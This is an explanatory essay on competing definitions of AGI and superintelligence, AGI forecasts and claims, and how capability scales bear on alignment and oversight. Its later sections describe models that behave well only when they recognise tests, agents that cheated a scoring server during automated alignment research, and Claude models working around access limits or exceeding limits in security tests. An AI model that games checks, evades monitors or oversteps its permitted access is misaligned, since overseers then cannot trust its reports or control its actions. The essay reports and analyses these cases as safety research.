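These conditions are much more specific than "much smarter". Chojecki also wants testers to publish the thresholds beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a result. The required margin over the experts tests whether the system's lead is real, but that lead can be small. The margin is the system's average lead divided by the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and it must be at least 2. Suppose the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point, so a lead of 2 points passes. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 points, so a lead of 0.2 points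 passes.

The scores also stop at a ceiling. One passage in the paper suggests setting it at the level of an expert team, and another at the level of a typical well-educated adult. A system slightly above the ceiling and one a thousand times better both score 1, so the combined score is least informative where superintelligence begins. Because of the self-improvement conditions, a system that outperformed every expert group in the world but could not improve itself would not be AAI-5, although it would be an ASI for Genewein and colleagues.

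Chojecki proves a theorem that an AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", will become superintelligent in finite time. The proof assumes, among other things, that resources keep coming and that every score rises by at least a minimum amount per unit of resources until it reaches its threshold. The conclusion follows easily from these assumptions. The real dispute is whether AI systems would keep improving like that, which the proof doesn't establish. Chojecki tested no real systems and left the tasks themselves to later papers, and nobody has yet made the measurement that the scale describes.

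### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's version of the term also requires that people can control the system. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes the company's goal as a "subordinate, controllable AI" that always serves people. It would tend to specialise in particular fields and have limits on its autonomy. Suleyman contrasts this with a system designed to beat all people at all tasks.

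The change affects both parts of the usual definition. A humanist superintelligence can be specialised rather than general. Suleyman's main example is medical superintelligence, with "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and strong planning in hospitals. On Morris and colleagues' grid, such a system would probably be narrow, and expert-level performance would put it below the superhuman level. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved at most about 20%. That result supports a claim of superhuman performance on those cases, but is little evidence of it in other fields.

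Good treated control as separate from ultraintelligence. A passage from a later book, reproduced on Bookmate, calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine that escaped control would still be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but it would not be a humanist superintelligence by Microsoft's.

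This makes the term useful for stating what the company intends to build, but poor for describing what it has built. "Humanist superintelligence is controllable" is true by definition, so it provides no evidence about any actual system. Suleyman acknowledges that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. Specialisation may make a system easier to control, but it does not ensure control, since a system that knows only chemistry could still do great harm.

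Combining capability and human control in one term also hides a possible trade-off between them. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will give up maximum capability to prioritize human control. An outsider would need separate grades for capability and control to see how much capability the company gives up.

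## How the scales shape forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on both how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve and how good they think a system must be to count as AGI. Two people can therefore name different years while expecting the same events.

Suppose three forecasters use the same list of 100 tasks. At the start of 2027 the best system fails 40 of them, and all three expect the number of failures to halve every year. They differ only in how many tasks a system must pass to count as AGI.

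| Forecaster | Passes required | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | Start of 2028 |
| Ben | 95 | Start of 2030 |
| Chloe | 99 | Spring 2032 |

Ana's and Chloe's forecasts are more than four years apart, yet the two agree about every test result in between. Both expect the rise from 60 passes to 80 to take one year and the rise from 80 to 99 to take another 4.3. If failures halved every six months, their forecasts would be only about two years apart, so the pass mark matters less when progress is fast. An interviewer could discover the agreement by asking how many tasks the best system will pass at the start of 2029, since all three forecasters would answer 90. A different reference group or aggregation rule can move the forecast date in the same way.

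Real forecasts can differ by much more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites older expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart, even though machines that met the first description would seem to leave little labour to automate.

### Two forecasts from Google DeepMind

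On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI, the lowest of three levels in Legg's account, can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which is close to level 2 on Morris and colleagues' grid. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists, and ASI goes beyond that. Scoring the forecast would require deciding which people and tasks "typically" covers.

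Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. Hassabis's date is later than Legg's, but his target is also harder, so the two men could agree completely about the next three years.

Hassabis has also proposed testing a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is unusually clear, but it measures only one ability, which almost no human has. Genewein and colleagues, who work for the company Hassabis runs, quote an earlier version of the test and treat it as a possible requirement for ASI. Hassabis could therefore count a system that passed as AGI, while his company's researchers could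 treat the same result as evidence of ASI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will call AGI, which no test result could confirm.

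Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had made a similar claim in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman had defined AGI in that conversation as an AI that could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post did not mention this standard. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra might be able to build such a company, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw one.

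Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's official account announced the model with benchmark results and did not use the word AGI. Huang's interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

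### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The strongest evidence came from the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. The scores differ because of what the model can carry from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize, the standard software keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

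Playing with the standard software is a little like playing chess with a notebook but no memory of what you were thinking a move ago. Astra's score with that software ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending heavily on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, and much of its difficulty with the standard software was keeping track of what it had worked out.

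The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard software too, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill.

The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Leaving out those who failed probably makes the baseline harder to beat. With the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

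ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it was not changing its standard after the fact. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much real work has neither.

### Tests that Astra met, missed or never took

AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It had to rely on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The table adds other standards that featured in the dispute.

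| Test or definition | Position when Brockman and Huang made their claims |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter | Met, with 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 with standard software | Not met, although 62.7% was a record |
| Imitation game and Lovelace test | Evidence only from earlier models |
| Hendrycks score | The project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August |
| Building a $1 billion company | Not shown |
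| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not met, in the economist Basil Halperin's judgement |
| Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Impossible for software without a robot |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Undecided, with no agreed way to count the work |

Astra's other results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra would score much higher under a definition of AGI that gives mathematics a large weight than under one based on office work.

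The evidence also has to concern the system being graded. Within days of the claims, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is important evidence about OpenAI's research, but graders can't treat it as Astra's discovery.

### The objections to the claim

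Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Before Astra appeared, Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a general intelligence would do well on benchmarks, but that good benchmark results do not show flexibility or reliability.

Marcus's standards are not entirely consistent. He co-authored the definition based on a well-educated adult, but the ten tasks he proposed with Miles Brundage include writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. A system may skip two of the ten tasks, but the list still seems to demand more than the definition.

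Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was an AI system that moved some old iTunes playlists to Spotify only after he had supervised it for three hours, which illustrates the gap between finishing a task and being able to do it alone. But the system was GPT-5.6, an earlier model, so this is weak evidence about Astra, whose main improvement was in operating a computer.

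Two researchers who had popularised the idea of AGI had different complaints. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is an odd objection to calling a system human-level, since one that could do everything he can would qualify. Joscha Bach thought that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, which is a version of Chollet's view that efficient learning matters more than skill.

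Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such failures would count against Astra under a rule requiring competence at everything, but might not matter under a rule requiring competence at most tasks.

Halperin also suggested looking at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would expect higher returns elsewhere and demand more interest on loans. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. But Roytburg reports a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term yields on US government debt fell by an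 average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

This suggests that investors did not expect an economic explosion, but it does not show whether Astra is AGI. A system could match the median adult at most cognitive tasks and still take years to change the economy, because companies have to reorganise their work around it.

### Whether superintelligence follows quickly

People who accept that AGI has arrived may assume that the next level, ASI, is close. The scale doesn't support this assumption, because it ranks ASI above AGI but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

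In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave a separate reason to expect a short gap. People tend to picture a dull person and Einstein near opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but the two would be almost side by side on a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, because all human brains are very similar. If the distance from a mouse to the dull person were 100 units and the distance from there to Einstein were 2, a machine that covered the first distance in 25 years would, at the same pace, cover the second in six months.

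ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to this argument, since the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. But the units in the example are imaginary, and nobody knows how wide the human range is on a scale that would predict the speed of AI progress. Current systems also cross the human range at different times for different abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks score and zero for storing new memories. If a grade depends on the weakest ability, a system can stay in the human range for years after surpassing the best people at another ability.

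Even a quick passage from dull to brilliant would leave a system well short of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI, which is to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts. They describe four ways to get there from AGI, all of which could happen at once:

- **More scale.** Developers build larger models and give them more data and computing power.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace or greatly change the way they build and train models.
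- **Groups.** Many AGI systems divide up work and together achieve what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help even more with the next ones.

The last could be the fastest. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity that is growing, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A first doubling in 12 months would be followed by others in six months, three months and so on, and all the doublings together would take no more than 24 months. Real systems run into limits long before growth becomes infinite, but Genewein and colleagues do not know where those limits are for AI research.

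They also estimate the growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would mean a ten-billion-fold increase. However, if each equal step in ability needed ten times as much computing power as the last, this growth would produce only one step a year.

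### Several transformations instead of one

Many discussions treat the arrival of AGI as a single turning point in history. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformations may be more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

Some of these changes could happen without any system reaching a new level. They cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and a little under $1,000 after ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, work that only the largest companies can afford today would become available to almost anyone, and a scale that grades the best system would show no change.

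They list seven frictions that could slow or stop the move from AGI to ASI, with something that might overcome each.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text for training | Simulations and material that AI systems produce |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient computing |
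| Current methods | Neural networks may be unable to reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models may only recombine human concepts | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a fast, general test of superhuman ability | Tests that AI systems help to write and mark |
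| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

The friction from research getting harder is an example of how such an estimate works. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. But the extra AI researchers would speed up only the thinking and not the laboratory experiments.

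The abstraction barrier is harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with no science from Newton onward. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would first have to invent ideas such as universal gravitation. The famous proofs of 2026 do not settle whether the barrier exists, since a system can prove a very difficult theorem using existing concepts. Even if it does exist, large groups of AGI systems might still outperform human organisations through speed and numbers.

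Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that progress will either level off before AGI or continue fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. Progress would stop exactly at the human level only if several frictions became complete barriers at the same point. They think ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". This is far less definite than the claim that ASI must quickly follow AGI, and it is based on measurable trends rather than the order of the two terms.

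### A vague destination

Some critics say the argument over Astra shows that AGI is a poor concept. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI has published two definitions, one about economically valuable work and one about systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans the second definition refers to, and what the systems must be smarter at. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

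The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that a vague destination looks precise from far away. "London" is a good destination for somebody leaving Sydney, but no use to a taxi driver who is already there. The three invented forecasters show the same effect. Their dates were between 58 and 62 years away at the start of 1970, a difference of about 7%. At the start of 2027, Chloe's date is more than five times as far away as Ana's.

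Irving's point explains how AGI could be a useful research goal in 2002 and a source of constant argument in 2026. The differences between definitions began to matter once AI got close enough, even if the term itself got no worse. His reply is a weaker defense of using the term to make decisions now, when a company or government needs a precise definition.

The surveys with medians of 2047 and 2116 are a problem for Irving's view, because the goal did not look precise even to experts who thought it was decades away. The gap between the medians may come more from how people answer survey questions than from vagueness in the concept. Even so, it is a reason to distrust any distant forecast quoted without the exact wording of the question.

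### Judging a claim against explicit criteria

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for assessing such claims without trying to find the one true definition. A user first sorts the competing definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as doing tasks, replacing labour or learning efficiently, then scores each on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it later.

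The paper applies different definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance support the claim. Those based on a scheme of capabilities, psychological tests or learning efficiency do not. The economic definitions cannot settle it without evidence that AI is replacing labour, and if AGI is not a meaningful category, as another position holds, the question itself is misconceived.

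Huang's statement would do badly in the audit. He heads a company that sells AI chips, no outside body certified his claim, and the standard he had accepted in March no longer appeared by September. ARC Prize's test would do better, because the foundation published its conditions and said in advance what a perfect score would not prove. Under the audit, a financial interest is a reason for caution, even if the claim or standard turns out to be sound.

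The procedure itself has not been properly tested. One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so nobody knows whether a second person would reach the same scores. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Astra's results are a reason to repeat the assessment of learning efficiency, and whoever does so will have to choose between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

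## How the scales shape the alignment problem

An argument over whether a system is AGI can also affect which dangers people prepare for, because some frameworks link particular risks to particular levels. Morris and colleagues do this for both of their scales, performance and autonomy.

Morris and colleagues expect people to cause most of the danger below the Expert level of performance, by misusing systems deliberately or by accident. Systems at these levels also carry out many tasks incorrectly. Expert-level systems should make fewer mistakes, but they can replace staff in more industries, so Morris and colleagues expect job losses and economic disruption. They place the most extreme risks, such as human extinction, mainly at the Exceptional level and above. Their example is a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified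 goal.

The autonomy scale has its own list of example risks.

| Autonomy level | Example risks |
|---|---|
| 1, Tool | People lose skills; established industries suffer |
| 2, Consultant | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | One-sided emotional bonds with AI characters, rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5, Agent | Misalignment, concentration of power |

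Misalignment, a system's failure to pursue what people intend, therefore appears near the top of both scales. This placement is a reasonable guide to how much harm a misaligned system could do, since a more capable or independent one can do more, but misalignment can begin at lower levels. A coding agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the program is misaligned even if it is a mediocre programmer. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's alignment with human values as separate from its profile of abilities, so two systems with the same percentiles for all ten abilities could differ greatly in how safe they are.

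Morris and colleagues themselves give reasons not to rely on the level alone. The order in which a system acquires skills matters, because a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning may be dangerous. The speed of progress also matters, because if systems move up the levels faster than regulators and diplomats can respond, the first country to build a superintelligence might gain a large military advantage. That would be dangerous even if the system did exactly what its government wanted.

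### An autonomy level that assumes alignment

Morris and colleagues include alignment in their definition of the highest autonomy level. They write that a fully autonomous AI "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and consults people when necessary.

Suppose two unsupervised personal assistants have the same access to their owners' email and bank accounts. One does what its owner wants, while the other secretly moves money to buy more computing power. Only the first meets the definition of level 5. The second is just as independent but has no obvious place on the scale. Yet the table of risks lists misalignment as something level 5 introduces.

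One way to reconcile the two is to read level 5 as the designers' goal and misalignment as the risk that they fail to reach it. But then assigning the level requires knowing what a system is allowed to do and also having evidence that it is aligned, which is the hardest part to obtain. Feng and colleagues' scale avoids this difficulty, because an agent is at their level 5 whenever the user can only watch it or switch it off, however it behaves. A regulator would probably prefer that definition because it also covers badly behaved assistants, which most need a label.

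Keeping an AGI at a lower autonomy level would limit the damage it could do directly if it were misaligned, but the developer would still have to judge whether its advice was sound.

### The argument from oversight

Developers align today's language models largely by asking people which answers are better and training the models to give more answers like those. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works well when people can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that it would become difficult with superhuman models. Its example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run.

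The argument that superintelligence makes alignment a new kind of problem has three steps:

1. A superintelligent system outperforms the people who oversee it.
2. People cannot reliably judge work that is beyond their own abilities.
3. Behaviour that nobody can judge may go wrong without anyone noticing.

Whether a system outperforms its overseers depends on the task and on who the overseers are. AI systems have jagged profiles, so they can outmatch people at some tasks long before they are superintelligent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem for systems that Google DeepMind might use internally. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. DeepMind's case assumed that the company's AI systems would get oversight at least as good as its employees get. The review objects that AI systems work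 faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically read and may have narrow superhuman skills that reviewers don't understand. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once.

However, overseers can work in groups and use tools. A system that narrowly outperforms every individual would be superintelligent by Morris and colleagues' definition, but a team of specialists might still be able to check its work. A team is much less likely to be able to check a system that meets Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The argument is therefore stronger under the second definition, though parts of it already apply to systems that meet no definition of superintelligence.

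### Work that people can check

Judging work is often easier than doing it. Someone who has just learned chess can see that a grandmaster has given checkmate. A more important example is the mathematics of 2026, in which AI systems write proofs in the language Lean. A computer can check every step of such a proof, and nobody needs to understand how the system found it. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

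These proofs show that people can sometimes verify work they could not have produced. Software is a less clear case. Genewein and colleagues also mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Engineers can compare the outputs of the old and new versions, but that won't reveal a fault on an input they never try.

Most goals have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. If a system proposes a plan to shorten hospital waiting times, the results may take years to appear, and people will disagree about how much inconvenience for other patients is acceptable. A correct result also reveals little about how the system got it. An agent could break into a server for extra computing power and use it to produce a flawless proof, and Lean would accept the proof.

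Research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them. Methods include having one model criticise another's answer, having two models argue opposite sides, and splitting a difficult problem into easier parts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that identified conditions under which weak language models can and can't judge strong ones. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. Both studies fit a weaker form of the premise, in which judgement becomes less reliable as the gap grows, at a rate that depends on the task.

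### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

A system that learns from overseers may not copy their mistakes. Similarly, an editor asked to correct a child's essay can understand the request without adopting the child's misspellings. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happens when a small AI model trains a large one. The small model stood in for people and the large one for a future superhuman system.

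The experiment had three stages:

1. **Create the weak supervisor.** They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, including some it got wrong.
2. **Train the strong student.** They trained a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. **Find the ceiling.** They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

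share recovered = (student – supervisor) ÷ (ceiling – supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A recovery score of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest.

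| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | Effect of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Better when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
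| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | No improvement from intermediate models |

The large improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. This works when the student can already produce the right answer and the labels mainly indicate which question to answer. The method could do harm if the student were confidently wrong.

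The poor result on predicting people's preferences matters most for alignment, because companies use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work badly for superhuman models. They were still encouraged that students almost always outperformed their supervisors, since the training could have taught the students to copy their supervisors' errors.

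They also warned that the experiment may have been too easy in two ways. The large models had read a great deal of text by capable people, so good answers were already familiar to them. A superhuman system's most advanced knowledge may not come from such text, so it may be harder to bring out. The large models also had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, whereas a future system will know human errors very well. It might learn to give the answers people would approve of instead of the correct ones.

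### What followed

A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that the main limits are the weak model's quality and the strong model's training objective. The weak model's labels must be fairly accurate, and too much training on them makes the strong model copy their errors.

In April 2026, AI agents that designed the training methods themselves achieved a much higher score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the project, which used two small public models, one about eight times the size of the other. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat questions. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

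The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and worsened performance in coding. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

The 97% figure also depends on help that people would not have with a superhuman system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that knew the right answers and returned a score. The agents never saw the answers, but they could keep whatever raised the score. Nobody will have an answer key for questions that only a superintelligence can solve, so the methods will have to work without a way to measure success. Whether they can is uncertain,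 since results outside the original task were mixed.

Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It warns that research ideas from future AI systems may be too hard for people to check, which is the same problem the research is meant to solve.

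A more modest approach gives the weak model the easier job of criticising the strong model's answers instead of supplying its own. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model trained this way improves over successive rounds. This result weakens the claim that an overseer must be able to solve or fully judge a task to be useful. For example, a person who could not design a bridge might still notice that the plans have no footpath.

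Developers may also let AI systems supply more of their own training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) proposes a five-level ladder based on which parts of the training process people still have to provide. A higher level means less human supervision, but the paper warns that it does not amount to general intelligence or guarantee steady improvement. A system that sets its own tasks and marks its own answers still needs something outside that process to keep it aligned with what people intended.

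### The assumptions in DeepMind's safety plan

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues also expect AI to do much of the overseeing. The plan covers systems up to Exceptional AGI (level 4), where Morris and colleagues expect many extreme risks to emerge. It includes some forms of self-improvement but not the possibility that a system's goals drift over time.

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model whose goals match their own, using AI to help people judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee who may be working for a rival.

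Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people. They point out that in 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player ever. They also see AI systems becoming more general and know of no good argument that progress must stop at the human level. Chess alone would be weak evidence for the assumption, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but the later proofs of famous conjectures add to the evidence.

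The plan by Shah and colleagues also relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general ability will not make a large sudden jump if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. A single leap from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that could replace all human work would very probably bring a serious problem that nobody had foreseen. With smaller steps, researchers can test their methods on each new generation of systems and find faulty assumptions, and they need to plan only a few generations ahead.

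This assumption does not limit how fast AI improves over time. If AI systems speed up AI research, ten small steps that once took ten years might take one year. Shah and colleagues consider this acceleration plausible and expect to need AI's help with safety research to keep up. Each generation of aligned systems would help to align the next, a process they call bootstrapping. Bootstrapping depends on the first line of defence, because monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster and still not get it to do good safety research.

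The three assumptions are in some tension. If there is no human ceiling and progress can speed up, a plan that works at level 4 may be out of date soon after developers need it. Shah and colleagues can reply that they will extend the plan as they learn more, but faster progress could leave them less time to do so.

### How a method can fail suddenly

Oversight can fail suddenly even if ability improves smoothly. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. While it recognises only some tests, researchers will sometimes see it misbehave. Once it can recognise them all, it will pass every test, although its behaviour elsewhere may be no better.

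Even a gradual decline in overseers' ability to catch harmful actions can be hard to see. Suppose each new model tries to hide 100 harmful actions, and its overseers catch 50 from the first model, then 36, 24, 15 and 9 from the next four. Their records would make the models look increasingly safe, while the number of undetected harmful actions rose from 50 to 91. To notice the decline, the overseers would have to plant harmful actions themselves and count how many their checks missed, so smaller steps between models help only if somebody runs that kind of test.

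In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues doubt that weak-to-strong methods will carry over to real AGI or superintelligence. Such a system might resist training and have no reason to keep learning from a weaker teacher. It might also deceive its overseers in ways they could not detect.

The OpenAI experiment offers some evidence for gradual change, since on chess puzzles the students recovered less as the gap between the models widened, with no sudden collapse. But its students had no apparent reason to mislead their supervisors, so it can't rule out the failure that Zeng and colleagues describe but don't demonstrate. Developers would lose the most by wrongly assuming that this failure can't happen, which is a reason to keep a second line of defence.

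### Misaligned behaviour below superintelligence

Real systems have already acted against their developers' wishes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around limits on its access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during its internal evaluations.

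Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models were taking part in security exercises. Their instructions said that everything was simulated, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its public models, so this rate does not indicate how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

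Some incidents are better evidence of misalignment than others. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intentions, and they call harm that the system does not foresee a mistake. A model that attacks a real computer because its instructions describe a simulation may have made a mistake. A model that encounters a restriction and finds a way around it fits the definition of misalignment better, but the definition also requires harm, and there was little in the October cases.

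The incidents also don't show that Claude has a secret plan. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous long-term goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. A system can therefore cause trouble by pursuing an ordinary task too persistently.

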